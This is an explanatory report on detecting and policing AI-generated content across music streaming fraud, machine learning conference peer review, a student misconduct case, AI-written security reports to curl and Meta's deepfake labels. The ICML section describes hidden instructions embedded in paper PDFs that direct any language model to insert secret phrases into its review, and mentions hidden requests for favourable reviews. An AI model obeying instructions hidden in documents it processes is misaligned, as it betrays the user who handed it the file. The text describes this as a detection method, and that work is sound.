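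Whether the songs were AI-generated did matter to one of Smith's lies. In 2023 the Mechanical Licensing Collective (MLC), the US nonprofit that distributes certain streaming royalties to songwriters, stopped paying Smith and confronted him. It had asked how he could produce so much music so quickly, and his representatives replied that he was the human author and that none of the works were computer-generated. A good detector could have shown that this was false and given the MLC a reason to doubt everything else they said. But the volume of music had already made the MLC suspicious, and it stopped the payments before the question of authorship was settled.

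Smith pleaded guilty on 19 March 2026 to conspiracy to commit wire fraud. On 6 October, Judge John G. Koeltl sentenced him to 18 months in prison (U.S. Department of Justice, *North Carolina Man Sentenced To 18 Months In Prison*, 2026). The department's announcement called the crime, which involved songs at 20 cents apiece, "Super Intelligence-Assisted." *Music industry welcomes eighteen month prison sentence for streaming fraudster* (Cooke, 2026) reports that prosecutors had asked for nearly four years and that Smith agreed to return $8 million, less than the $10 million in the indictment. In explaining his sentence, the judge stressed how long the scheme had lasted and the millions in royalties it was meant to steal.

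Smith's lawyers argued that the fraud had little effect on any artist. The prosecution disputed this, but the loss to each artist was small. Eight million dollars over seven years is a little over $1 million a year, while streaming brought in more than $20 billion worldwide in 2024. A musician who earned $10,000 a year from streaming would have lost something like a dollar a year. The total was still $8 million of other people's money, and hardly any of them could have noticed the loss. Finding this kind of fraud therefore falls to the services and royalty collectors, who can see all the accounts together.

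### Which policies target fraud?

Streaming companies have responded to AI music with measures that do different things and need different evidence, though the trade and music press often describe them all as measures against fraud.

| Measure | Evidence needed | Direct effect |
|---|---|---|
| Deezer withholds royalties from manipulated streams | Listening behavior | Fraud earns nothing, whoever made the song |
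| Deezer pays much less once a user passes 1,000 streams | Number of plays | A single bot earns less |
| Deezer deletes AI tracks used for fraud | AI tag and listening behavior | Fraudsters lose those songs |
| Deezer deletes AI tracks with no plays for six months | AI tag and play count | The catalog shrinks |
| Deezer excludes AI tracks from recommendations | AI tag | Fewer people hear AI music |
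| Deezer lets users hide AI tracks | AI tag and the user's choice | Those users avoid AI music |
| Spotify removes spam | Evidence of spamming | Spammers lose their uploads |
| Tidal pays no royalties on AI tracks | AI origin | AI music earns nothing, even from real fans |
| Bandcamp bans AI tracks | AI origin | AI music leaves the site |

Withholding royalties from fake plays and paying the reduced rate after 1,000 streams both target the fraud directly, and neither requires anyone to know where the music came from. McEvoy describes the reduced rate as a defense against bots that play content endlessly. One of Smith's bots would have reached the 1,000-stream limit on its second day.

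Deezer announced the two kinds of deletion in July 2026. Removing AI tracks that fraudsters have used makes sense, because they could otherwise stream them again. It is less clear why this rule covers only AI tracks, when most of the fraud Deezer found involved other music. The six-month rule has a weaker connection to fraud. A song that nobody plays takes nothing from the royalty pool, and its uploader could as easily be a hobbyist as a fraudster keeping songs in reserve.

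Excluding AI tracks from recommendations stops some fraudsters from gaining real listeners, since fake plays can push a song into other people's recommendations. But it also hides AI songs by people who have never used a bot. Deezer could target fraud by excluding songs with manipulated streams, whether AI or people made them. If Deezer wants to favor human musicians, the AI tag is the right evidence, and the company doesn't need to allege fraud to justify the policy.

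Reports of Spotify's removals show how easily people confuse removing AI music with removing spam. We Rave You (2026), a dance-music magazine, reported that the company had removed 75 million AI-generated tracks in a fraud crackdown. Venable, apparently describing the same removals, says that one unnamed platform removed more than 75 million spam tracks over 12 months in which generative AI tools were spreading. Venable adds that the platform regards spam, impersonation and deceptive content as major threats. All three are kinds of conduct that don't require AI. Someone could, for example, upload the same human-made recording under hundreds of titles.

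Tidal and Bandcamp base their rules on a song's origin. According to Paste Magazine's *Over half of new Deezer uploads are AI-generated*, Tidal pays nothing for AI songs and Bandcamp bans them. In the example of 10,000 Deezer streams, Tidal's rule would cancel payment for 170 fraudulent streams and 30 genuine ones. It would miss the other 630 fraudulent streams, which would need another test. The rule might deter more fraud than that, because a cheaply made catalog like Smith's would earn nothing. Still, judging by the 630, plenty of fraudsters already manage without fully AI-generated songs.

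Bandcamp's ban is better understood as a decision about what kind of shop to be than as a measure against fraud like Smith's, since the site mainly sells music directly to fans and has no shared royalty pool for bots to drain. Fans who go there to support human musicians care about a song's origin for its own sake, so an accurate detector gives them the information they want.

Listeners want different things, though. In the 2026 Ipsos survey for Deezer that Wendel reports, of 9,000 people in eight countries, 41% of streaming users wanted to filter out fully AI-generated music, while 61% said they would listen to it at least once out of curiosity. In a separate survey, about a third of people felt indifferent to AI music, according to Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026).

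A filter suits this disagreement better than a ban. Deezer has promised to release one before the end of 2026 that will remove AI tracks, albums and artists from the search results of users who switch it on (Wendel, 2026, *AI music toggle lets users filter content*). The filter can work without proof of an uploader's motives, and a musician whose work is wrongly labelled as AI would lose some listeners but not be branded a fraud.

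Deezer tags only fully AI-generated songs, but 80% of people in the same Ipsos survey wanted labels on both those and AI-assisted music. AI assistance is harder to label because much of what happens in a studio leaves no trace that a listener could check. If a songwriter asked a chatbot for a second verse and then sang it herself, a service would probably have to ask her in order to label the song.

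## AI-written peer reviews at machine learning conferences

Machine learning researchers publish mainly at conferences, where volunteers from the field review submissions. Some conferences forbid reviewers from using AI, so proof that AI wrote a review matters far more there than it does for a product review or a song.

### Two policies at one conference

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) received 24,661 papers for its 2026 meeting, nearly four times as many as in 2023. In 2025 it had banned reviewers from using large language models (LLMs). Before the 2026 meeting, the organizers surveyed past reviewers. Of the 74 who replied, about 40% strongly preferred to review under a ban and about 30% strongly preferred to be allowed to use LLMs. *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2025) therefore announced two policies that would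 run side by side.

Policy A prohibits language models at every stage of reviewing, except for inadvertent use through tools such as web search and spelling checkers. Under Policy B, reviewers may use a model to understand the paper and related work and to polish their own text, but not to judge the paper or draft the review. Under ICML's rules, authors could insist on Policy A for their paper, and each reviewer had to follow one policy for all their assigned papers.

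| What the reviewer did | AI wording in the review? | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote the review, then had a chatbot polish it | Yes | Violation | Allowed |
| Asked a chatbot to explain a concept in the paper | No | Violation | Allowed |
| Asked a chatbot for the paper's weaknesses, then wrote the review by hand | No | Violation | Violation |
| Had a chatbot write the whole review | Yes | Violation | Violation |

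The same polished review, shown in the first row, is a violation from one reviewer and acceptable from another. In the third row, the reviewer breaks both policies but leaves no AI wording for a text detector to find. Rules can also differ within one conference. In 2026, NeurIPS, another large machine learning conference, barred reviewers in its datasets track from using any language model, while its main track ran an experiment with approved AI support.

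An anonymous survey after the ICML meeting lets us estimate how much a perfect detector of AI use would have revealed under each policy. Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, found that 91.5% of reviewers under Policy B said they had used a language model, and 36.5% admitted at least one forbidden use. Proof that a Policy B reviewer had used a model would therefore raise the chance that they had broken the rules from 36.5% to about 40% (36.5 ÷ 91.5). Under Policy A, where 22.5% admitted using a model, the same proof would raise the chance from 22.5% to nearly 100%. Reviewers may well have under-reported their violations, and the organizers excluded those they had already caught, but the contrast between the policies doesn't depend on the exact figures.

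### Phrases hidden in the papers

ICML enforced Policy A with instructions hidden in the papers rather than with an ordinary text detector. The organizers compiled a dictionary of 170,000 phrases and drew two at random for each paper, as Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues explain in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*. They then added an instruction to the paper's PDF, invisible to human readers, that told any language model to include both phrases in its review. If a reviewer gave the file to a chatbot and pasted the answer into the review form, the review would usually contain both phrases.

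The method came from Rao, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews*. They point out that a style-based detector may repeatedly accuse the same person if she writes like a machine. Random phrases avoid this problem because the organizers choose them without regard to how anyone writes.

The dictionary contains about 14 billion possible pairs of phrases. Suppose an honest reviewer happens to use eight phrases from the dictionary. Her review then contains 28 pairs, and the chance that one of them is the pair hidden in her paper is 28 in 14 billion, or about 1 in 500 million. Adding up these chances for every review gives an upper limit on the risk of even one false flag:

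P(any false flag) ≤ pairs that occur by chance in all reviews ÷ possible pairs

With 28 pairs of phrases in each of the roughly 53,000 Policy A reviews, the limit is about 1 in 10,000. The number of phrases, eight, is invented, but the organizers also estimated the risk at 1 in 10,000. That figure covers only coincidence. A reviewer might also have noticed the hidden instruction and mentioned it in the review, so a person checked every flagged case.

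Keeping false alarms so rare meant that the check missed many AI-written reviews. Most models followed the hidden instruction more than 80% of the time in the organizers' tests, but reviewers could remove the instruction or reword the output, and the method was publicly known for almost the whole review period. The check flagged 1.5% of Policy A reviews. When Kim and colleagues ran Pangram on a sample, it classified between 41% and 53% of reviews under that policy as AI-generated or mixed, depending on whether the reviewer had asked for Policy A or only accepted it. That would mean more than 20,000 reviews, although some may have involved only a grammar checker that the policy allowed.

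Hidden instructions also raise a question of authorization. Under its 2026 rules, the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) treats hiding a request for a positive review in one's paper as attempted collusion. ICML's organizers also hid instructions in papers, but they were responsible for the integrity of the reviews and did not ask for favorable ones.

### From 795 reviews to 497 rejected papers

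The check caught 795 reviews by 506 reviewers, and the organizers deleted those reviews. They also deleted every review by the 51 people who had the hidden phrases in more than half of their reviews, and removed those people from the reviewer pool.

ICML also rejected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions. For each submission, the co-authors must nominate one of themselves as a "reciprocal" reviewer, who reviews other people's papers in return. The organizers rejected the submission if the nominee broke Policy A, even when the other co-authors had never used a chatbot.

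In the first version of the announcement, Agarwal and colleagues attributed the 497 rejected papers to 506 reciprocal reviewers, which they corrected on 26 March 2026. Of the 506 reviewers caught, 398 were reciprocal reviewers for papers still under consideration. The number of rejected papers is higher than 398 presumably because some reviewers were the nominee for more than one. For the same conduct, the other 108 reviewers lost their reviews but no papers.

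The hidden phrases showed that a language model had processed the paper and that some of its output was in the review. To call this a violation, ICML also needed to know that a rule against it existed, that the reviewer had been told of the rule and had agreed to it, and that the reviewer was assigned Policy A. The organizers had records of all this. They displayed the assigned policy on each reviewer's console and repeated it on every assigned paper. According to the announcement, they assigned Policy A only to reviewers who had chosen it or said that either policy would do.

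The organizers wrote that they were making no judgment about the quality of the flagged reviews "or the reviewers' intentions." Some of the 506 reviewers may have set out to avoid the work, and others may have read the paper closely and wanted help with their English, but both groups had broken their agreement under Policy A.

According to Kim and colleagues, the same check flagged nearly 1,000 of some 34,000 Policy B reviews (about 2.9%), and ICML took no action. So more reviews containing the hidden phrases went unpenalized than were penalized. Some of the flagged Policy B reviews probably did break the policy, because a chatbot had written them from scratch. But a reviewer could also have ended up with the same two phrases by uploading the paper to ask a chatbot about a theorem and later having it polish her review.

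### Did the ban change the outcome?

ICML tested whether its choice of policy affected which papers it accepted, and Kim and colleagues published the results in September 2026. Submitters had allowed Policy B for 16,877 papers, and the organizers moved a random tenth of these to Policy A. The conference accepted 27.0% of the papers it had moved and 26.5% of the others. On a scale from 1 to 6, the moved papers had an average score of 3.31 and the others 3.32.

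Reviews of the papers left under Policy B were about 7% longer, and area chairs, the senior researchers who oversee each paper's reviewing, rated those reviews slightly higher. Adjusting for length halved the difference in ratings. The researchers also compared reviews of 940 papers that each had reviewers randomly assigned to both policies. The scores under the two policies differed by an average of 0.002 points, and the ratings of review quality did not differ measurably.

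The experiment compared two policies rather than reviews with and without AI, because many reviewers under Policy A used a model anyway. Pangram classified as human-written about 59% of the reviews of papers moved to Policy A and 37% of the reviews of papers left under Policy B. With a gap of 22 percentage points, a large average effect of AI on scores should still have been visible. For example, if AI involvement had raised a review's score by half a point, the two groups' average scores would have differed by about 0.11 points rather than 0.01. AI might still have made some reviews too harsh and others too generous, and nobody checked whether the reviews were correct.

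ICML rejected 497 papers over a practice that had little measurable effect on its decisions when a different policy allowed some of it. The penalties can still be justified, because authors who insisted on Policy A had been promised reviews without language models, and the reviewers had agreed to provide them. The case for punishment rests on that promise, and would be weaker if ICML had needed to prove harm.

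### ICLR punished false claims instead

In November 2025, researchers complained about strangely wordy reviews of papers submitted to ICLR 2026. One of them, Graham Neubig of Carnegie Mellon University, offered a reward to anyone who could scan the reviews for AI text, according to Slashdot's *Major AI Conference Flooded With Peer Reviews Written Fully By AI* (2025). Pangram's chief executive replied the next day. Pangram classified 15,899 of about 75,800 reviews (21%) as fully AI-generated and found some AI involvement in more than half. To check for false positives, the company ran its model on ICLR reviews from 2022, and the model classified none as fully AI-generated.

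Under ICML's Policy A, this would have meant nearly 16,000 violations. But ICLR allowed reviewers to use language models if they disclosed it, kept the papers confidential, and took responsibility for everything they submitted, including any false claims. A reviewer who met these conditions could submit a review that a model had written.

Proof of AI origin could still have exposed reviewers who had not disclosed using AI, but the chairs announced that November that they would use detectors to decide which reviews to examine, and that area chairs would judge which were poor. They then ran two detectors on every review and told area chairs which ones both had classified as entirely AI-generated. Area chairs were to treat this as one sign of possible low quality, much like a review being far too short. ICLR explained in its retrospective that the chairs did not want to punish people who had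 used AI for the writing but whose judgments were reasonable. Reviewers who repeatedly wrote poor reviews would lose their place in the pool, as in earlier years.

This spared careful reviewers but left the disclosure rule with little force. The chairs reported no penalty for reviewers whose only fault was failing to disclose that they had used a chatbot.

The chairs were stricter about papers that cited publications that do not exist. An invented reference broke the rule against false claims whether a person or a chatbot had made it up. Software compared each reference with several databases and a web search. It made many mistakes, for instance when authors had translated a foreign title into English, so at least three people examined every paper with a suspicious reference. The chairs rejected papers whose references were confirmed to be invented and let the authors appeal.

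For 2027, ICLR will collect better evidence about how people use AI. Its *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews* requires anyone who uses a model to also submit the assessment they wrote beforehand and their exchanges with the model. Organizers can compare the two to see whether the opinions were the reviewer's own. A dishonest reviewer could have AI write the "original" assessment too. The policy counts this as misrepresentation, and a detector might help uncover it.

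### Position papers at NeurIPS

The NeurIPS 2026 track for position papers, which argue for a point of view rather than report new results, required humans to write the text. Authors could use AI only for copy-editing and similarly minor changes, and had to declare how they used it. The chairs screened 969 submissions with the detector Pangram, which divides a paper into short passages and scores it by the percentage that seem to contain AI text.

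At first, 28.2% of the papers scored 100%. Because a passage of some 300 words might trigger a flag when AI had written only part of it, the chairs repeated the test with passages of about 100 words. They then combined the scores with other evidence, as NeurIPS reported:

| Pangram score | Other evidence | Papers | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 90% | None required | 77 | Rejected |
| At least 80% | An author had submitted several papers alone, or had another paper rejected | 79 | Rejected |
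| At least 50% | Authors declared no AI use, or made no declaration | 22 | Rejected |
| 80% to 90% | None | 123 | Rejected unless the authors could show that they had complied |

The first three groups, 178 papers in all, normally had no right of appeal. The detector's score was relevant evidence because the rule was about who wrote the words. The chairs had also tested Pangram on 159 papers from a 2022 conference that predated ChatGPT, and all had scored below 50%.

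It is less certain that a high score meant forbidden use. The chairs tested this by having a model edit ten human-written passages in various ways. Pangram flagged none of the versions that the rule might permit, which included heavy copy-editing and translation. But zero errors in ten tries is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 26%, at 95% confidence. Such errors do not necessarily average out over a long paper. If an author wrote in Korean and had AI translate the whole text, whatever made one passage look machine-written would probably affect the others too.

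The other evidence varied in strength. If the authors declared that they had used no AI, a high score suggested that the declaration was false. A high score could similarly have been evidence against Michael Smith's claim to have written his songs himself. Another rejected paper by a co-author is much weaker evidence of who wrote this one.

The 123 authors or teams in the last group could submit a version history containing the paper before AI editing, just after it, and in its final form. They had to show that AI had added no new substance and that humans had checked the result. A version history would be much better evidence of this than a detector score, but only people who had saved their drafts could provide one. The chairs accepted that authors who believed they had used AI responsibly were often indistinguishable from those who had broken the rule. They put the burden of proof on authors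 because reviewers would otherwise have to do the checking.

### A student accused by a detector

In November 2024, Orion Newby, a first-year student at Adelphi University in New York State, submitted an essay for a world civilization course. Newby is autistic, and a tutor from the university's support program had helped him with the essay. His professor, Micah Oelze, gave it a zero and reported him for using AI after the detection service Turnitin gave it an AI score of 100%.

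Newby denied that AI had written it but, according to Oelze's report, said he had used Grammarly, which can correct grammar and generate text. His parents ran the essay through two other detectors, one of them Grammarly's own, and both gave a 0% chance of AI writing. The university nevertheless found him responsible and ordered him to attend a plagiarism workshop. Michael LaCombe, the academic integrity officer who issued the finding, also rejected his appeal.

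On 28 January 2026 a state trial judge annulled the finding and ordered the university to remove it from Newby's record (Marber, 2026, *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ*). The judge's reasons were that the university had not let Newby have an adviser of his choice, though its own rules promised one, that LaCombe had not considered the results from the other two detectors, and that an appeal to the person who made the original decision was not meaningful.

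The judge also relied on an email that Oelze sent Newby after the finding. Oelze wrote that he had expected the integrity office to make its own decision, and he encouraged Newby to tell LaCombe that he disagreed and had not used AI. Marber held that the email undermined the accusation. It could also be read as friendly advice about procedure, but it shows that the accuser had expected someone else to weigh the evidence before the university found Newby responsible.

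New York courts ask only whether a private university acted arbitrarily or failed to follow its own rules, and Judge Marber did not determine who wrote the essay. Plagiarism Today's *Adelphi Student Wins AI Plagiarism Lawsuit* (2026) reported that she had found the allegations "completely false," which goes further than her written decision. The tutor might have been able to say who wrote the essay, and earlier drafts could have shown how the text developed, but Marber describes no attempt by the university to consult either. The Turnitin score did not show whether Newby had used Grammarly to fix his commas or to write his paragraphs.

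Adelphi defended its decision in court papers. According to Newsday, it called Turnitin "reliable, accurate and an important tool" and said that Oelze had also considered the essay's content and drawn on ten years of grading thousands of papers.

Conferences' broader argument for detection is that a ban nobody can check will mostly burden the people who obey it. Rao and colleagues note how easily a reviewer can upload a paper and ask for a review. The NeurIPS chairs concluded that authors' declarations were not enough because so many papers appeared to break their rule. At ICML, more than a fifth of surveyed Policy A reviewers admitted using a model after agreeing not to, which supports the chairs' conclusion.

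Marber's ruling leaves universities free to use detectors. Adelphi could have kept Turnitin and still met most of her objections by letting Newby bring an adviser, weighing the conflicting scores, and having someone other than LaCombe decide his appeal.

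## AI-written security reports to the curl project

Anyone with the code can test a report of a software flaw, whereas a peer review is hard to prove wrong. But testing takes time, and the volunteers who maintain curl, a free tool for transferring data over the internet, ran short of it when chatbots made flaw reports easy to write.

People run curl as a command or, more often, use it unknowingly inside other programs. Daniel Stenberg, its founder and leader, estimates that it has about thirty billion installations, in phones, cars, televisions and elsewhere. The team that assesses its security reports had six members in October 2026 (Stenberg, 2026, *curl 8.23.0*).

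A bug bounty pays outsiders for reporting security flaws that a project's developers confirm. Researchers report each flaw privately so that the developers can fix it before attackers learn of it. The project then publishes the flaw under a CVE number, its identifier in a worldwide catalog of vulnerabilities. curl opened its bounty in April 2019 on HackerOne, a platform for such reports. According to Stenberg's *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026), it led to 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and paid over $100,000.

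Asking a chatbot for a flaw in curl and submitting its answer takes a few minutes. According to Stenberg (2025), in *Death by a thousand slops*, each report then occupied three or four people for half an hour to three hours each, or 1.5 to 12 hours of work in total. Some of his colleagues had only about three hours a week for curl, so one false report could take up all of that time.

### The flood of 2025

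In May 2025 Stenberg announced that everyone who reported a flaw would have to say whether they had used AI. The project would immediately ban anyone who sent "AI slop," his term for worthless AI-made reports. He added that the project had not yet received a single valid report made with AI help (quoted in Willison, 2025).

By early July the project had averaged about two security reports a week that year, with eight in the most recent week. Stenberg classed about 20% of the year's reports as AI slop. Only about 5% were genuine vulnerabilities, compared with more than 15% in earlier years.

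A filter that removed all the obvious slop would have raised the share of valid reports only from 5% to about 6%. Out of 100 reports, it would have discarded 20 and left 80, of which 5 were genuine, so the team would still have had to rule out the other 75. Stenberg suspected that AI was behind many of those too. If it was behind all 75 and none of the 5 genuine reports, a perfect AI detector would have solved the problem, at least for a while.

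The project ended its bug bounty on 31 January 2026, after Stenberg proposed the change on 14 January. In a notice quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, the project blamed "too strong incentives to find and make up 'problems' in bad faith." Stenberg had earlier thought many of the senders sincerely believed they were helping. Ending the reward meant the team didn't have to work out who was lying and who had trusted a chatbot, although he expected some of the sincere senders to continue.

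The bounty probably wasn't the only cause of the increase in reports to curl. HackerOne compared curl with other open-source projects that paid bounties, including Ruby, Node and Rails. Those projects' report volumes had stayed mostly flat or fallen slightly over the previous four quarters, while curl's had risen sharply. Stenberg suspected the bounty was a large part of the cause, but could not say why curl suffered more than other projects that offered one.

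### Good bugs from AI tools

While the team was dealing with AI slop, other people were using AI to find real bugs in curl. In autumn 2025 the AI tool ZeroPath listed more than 600 potential issues in the code, according to a post by Stenberg about a hacking competition. By January he knew of over a hundred good AI-assisted reports that had led to fixes, according to a Swedish news report quoted in *curl Removes Bug Bounties*.

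In a May post collected in *curl up 2026 summary* (Stenberg, 2026), Stenberg estimated that scans with ZeroPath, OpenAI's Codex Security and tools from the security company Aisle had prompted 200 to 300 bug fixes over the previous eight to ten months. Probably a dozen or more of the findings were vulnerabilities serious enough to publish.

This period overlaps with the months when fewer than one incoming report in twenty was valid. Aisle's engineers had skilled people check their software's findings, and they wrote dozens of code changes for curl themselves. By autumn 2026 their work had led to the publication of 35 vulnerabilities in curl, more than any other group or individual had found. A detector of AI involvement would have flagged their findings along with the worthless AI-written reports.

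### How the reports changed in 2026

When the bounty ended, the project also moved its reporting from HackerOne to GitHub, a site for sharing code. The flood of reports shrank substantially, but Stenberg (2026) couldn't tell how much of the drop was due to the move. GitHub's reporting system was awkward, so the project returned to HackerOne on 1 March, still without rewards.

On 22 April, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that slop was no longer a problem. Almost every report now involved AI, judging by the wording and by how often several people reported the same flaw in great detail, but most were very good. A summary of the post, daily.dev's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), puts the share of confirmed vulnerabilities at about 15–16%, close to its level before the flood of slop. In the table below, the April volume comes from Stenberg's weekly email of 11 April 2026, and the last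 row comes from his autumn posts in *curl on OSS-Scanner*.

| Period | Reports received | Confirmed vulnerabilities | Reports involving AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | not given | over 15% | not given |
| January to early July 2025 | about 2 a week | about 5% | at least 20% |
| April 2026 | a little over double the 2025 rate | about 15–16% | almost all |
| Autumn 2026 | hundreds in a few months | not given | all |

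When a reader asked what the project had done to improve the reports, Stenberg, posting as bagder (2026), replied, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed." His answer leaves out that curl had ended its bounty a few weeks earlier, which may well have put off careless senders. But in an informal poll, people from more than twenty other projects, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, told him they were seeing the same trend. Ending curl's bounty can't have improved the reports sent to those projects, so better tools are probably the main reason.

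By Stenberg's account, if curl had rejected every AI-assisted report in May 2025, it would have discarded no valid ones. By autumn 2026, the same rule would have discarded nearly every report curl received. The likelihood ratio of AI involvement was then effectively 1, as it was for Rytr's customers, so it no longer helped distinguish valid reports from invalid ones. It is hard to say whether AI-assisted reports are now better than unassisted ones, because curl receives hardly any unassisted reports for comparison.

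The rule would also have discarded the report of the most serious flaw reported to curl in about three years. On 15 September 2026, Luna Tong of Anthropic reported a bug she had found with OSS Scanner, the company's new service for checking open-source code. If someone used curl to upload a file to a malicious server, the server could, under rare conditions, run its own code on that person's computer. The team confirmed the bug within hours and moved the next release forward two weeks, to 14 October. That release fixed 24 vulnerabilities. An earlier release that year had fixed 18, then a record, and one of those had been in the code for 25 years, according to SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* (2026).

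A filter trained on the 2025 reports would have become outdated without anyone noticing. In slides for a talk, Stenberg listed typical signs of slop, such as excessive politeness and perfect English without typos. Reports of real flaws are likely to show the same signs if people use a chatbot to write them. To retrain the filter, the project would need new verdicts on AI-assisted reports, but it would have none if it deleted those reports unread. A project that filters by origin should therefore check a random sample of the reports it rejects.

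### Testing the claim itself

In a guide to reporting flaws, Stenberg wrote that it rarely matters to maintainers whether someone found a flaw by accident, by reading the source code or with AI. They want to know whether it is real and how serious it is. He asks for a reproducer, which is a script or small program that the team can run to see the flaw happen.

curl already tests proposed code changes this way. About 200 automated checks run on each proposal, and no human needs to spend time on it until it passes. In January 2026, when other projects were complaining of AI-made junk among their code contributions, Stenberg said that curl did not have this problem. The checks work equally well on code from a person or a chatbot.

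Security reports are harder to automate because a reproducer shows only that something happens, not that it endangers anyone. On 5 November 2026 OSS Scanner sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities, each with a reproducer. Stenberg gave the team's initial verdicts:

| Verdict | Findings |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

Of the 45 findings, 41 identified a real problem, but only 5 of those were vulnerabilities. The one completely wrong finding included advice that would have introduced the weakness it reported. The team had recently raised its threshold for calling something a vulnerability, so a year earlier it might have classed a few of the other 36 bugs as vulnerabilities.

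An earlier scan with Anthropic's Mythos model had a similar result on a smaller scale. It listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, and the curl team accepted one. Three of the others were behavior that curl's documentation already explained, and the fourth was an ordinary bug.

Judging severity takes knowledge of how people use the software. One reporter found that curl could accept the wrong security certificate for a web address that began with a dot. The team fixed this in December 2025 but declined to call it a vulnerability, because such addresses don't work on the public internet and an attack would almost certainly require access to the victim's machine. Nobody disputed that the bug existed, which is all a reproducer could have shown. The reporter appealed to MITRE, the organization that oversees disputes about CVE numbers. MITRE asked the project for its reasons three times before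 agreeing with it on 24 June 2026.

### Making junk less worthwhile

Before starting a costly check, a project can look at several other signals or change what a sender stands to gain.

| Measure | What it can show | Main weakness | Burden on an honest newcomer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working demonstration | The behavior is real | It may be harmless or documented | Some technical work |
| Reporter's record | Whether past reports held up | A banned user can open a new account | High, because newcomers have no record |
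| Disclosure of AI use | What the reporter admits to | Easy to lie about, and now true of every report | Low, unless honesty brings extra questions |
| Refundable deposit | The reporter is confident | Sincere people can be confident and wrong | High for anyone who can't spare or send the money |
| No reward | The reporter isn't after a bounty | Some want recognition or wrongly think they are helping | Loss of possible income |

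The demonstration is the only one of these that tests the report's claim. AI has also made demonstrations much easier to produce. Stenberg says this part of a reporter's work used to be really complicated and now takes "a prompt or two." That doesn't weaken demonstrations as evidence, because the team can still run the script and see what it does. Polished prose, by contrast, was only a sign of effort, and it stopped being one when chatbots could produce it.

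For a deposit, some arithmetic shows how much depends on the reward. Suppose that writing a report costs nothing, the reward is B, and the project keeps a deposit D if the report is invalid. A sender whose report has probability p of being valid can expect to gain

p × B − (1 − p) × D

With curl's average reward of about $1,150 and no deposit, a report with a 1% chance of success is worth $11.50 on average to its sender. A $50 deposit, lost if the report failed, would make reports unprofitable only if their chance of success was below about 4%. At 5%, the average for early 2025, a sender would still gain about $10 per report on average, so a modest deposit would not have stopped a typical sender motivated by money.

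If there is no reward, anyone who pays the same deposit to file an uncertain report loses money on average. A careful beginner with a 15% chance of being right would lose an average of $42.50. Dropping the reward and charging no deposit removes the profit from junk reports without imposing this loss. Stenberg also rejected a fee because international payments and refunds would create more work, and because it would keep out some people with genuine findings.

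Most reports to curl come from people who have never sent it one before, many of them using pseudonyms, so a rule that favored established reporters would give most senders lower priority. Stenberg has still wished for limits on how often people can report, a minimum account age and a way for projects to share information about senders. Capping the number of reports from a new account seems the mildest of these measures, because a beginner who found one real bug could still report it.

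The project's threat to ban and publicly ridicule anyone who sends slop is harsher. It may deter people who send junk on purpose, but it also applies to a student who believed what a chatbot told her.

There is little evidence on how many good reporters these measures drove away. Stenberg wrote in his weekly email of 13 March 2026 that nobody who reported a flaw had questioned the lack of a reward, but people who had lost interest would not have written in. The project paid rewards only in January that year, yet it had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities by November. The bounty had produced 87 in nearly seven years. Better AI tools probably explain much of this increase, so it doesn't show that newcomers were unaffected, but valid reports kept coming after payments ended.

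The number of reports has since become a problem in itself. By late May 2026 curl was receiving more than one a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. If each still took 1.5 to 12 hours of work, one report a day would take about 10 to 84 hours a week. Screening out junk can't reduce this workload much, because most of the reports describe real bugs.

The team refused all vulnerability reports in July. According to Stenberg (2026), it received only one, which was sent to his private email address and which he ignored. Since 26 October the project has asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public, so that outsiders can help assess and fix them. Public reporting also lets attackers read about flaws slightly earlier, so the project still handles serious ones in private.

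## Election deepfakes: Meta's labels and the Biden robocall trial

The curl team can run a script to see whether a reported bug is real, but a platform has no such test for whether a political video will mislead voters. It can check for AI instead, which is roughly what Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and Threads, did when it began labeling AI content in 2024. A few months earlier, a consultant had used a deepfake, a convincing fake recording of a real person, to imitate President Joe Biden in a phone call to thousands of New Hampshire voters. Nobody disputed that AI had produced the voice, but a jury, a regulator and a federal court came to different conclusions about the consultant.

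### A misleading video made without AI

In October 2022 Biden went to vote with his adult granddaughter. They exchanged "I Voted" stickers. He placed hers above her chest, where she told him to, and kissed her on the cheek. Just over six months later, a Facebook user posted a seven-second clip that looped the moment of contact, so that Biden appeared to be touching her inappropriately. The user called him a "sick pedophile" in the caption.

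Another user reported the post, and Meta left it up. The case went to the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions. At the time, Meta's rule on manipulated media covered only videos generated or altered with AI that showed people saying words they had never said. The editor of the Biden clip had not used AI, and the clip misrepresented what Biden did rather than what he said. In February 2024 the Board upheld Meta's decision, adding that the loop was too obvious to fool an average viewer.

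The Board nevertheless called the rule incoherent and "inappropriately focused on how content has been created." Experts had told it that content altered without AI is common and can be just as misleading, and it noted that most phones have editing features. It asked Meta to name the harms it wanted to prevent, such as interference with the right to vote. It also wanted the rule to cover audio and depictions of people doing things they hadn't done, whatever tools were used. The Board said Meta should leave up altered posts that broke no other rule, with a label saying that they were significantly altered and could mislead.

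To apply that label, a moderator has to decide how much an edit changed the meaning and whether it would deceive viewers. Even a perfect AI detector could not determine either. The answers aren't always obvious to people either. The Biden clip might not have qualified for the label, since the Board thought the alteration was obvious.

### From "Made with AI" to "AI info"

Meta introduced a different kind of label in May 2024. Meta's *Labeling AI Content* (2025) says the Board recommended labels for "AI-altered media that could mislead," which omits the Board's point that the method shouldn't matter. Meta's labels also didn't depend on whether a post could mislead anyone. The company applied them when it found industry-standard markers of AI in an image, such as signed metadata, or when the uploader disclosed the use of AI. Neither condition would have put a label on the looped Biden clip.

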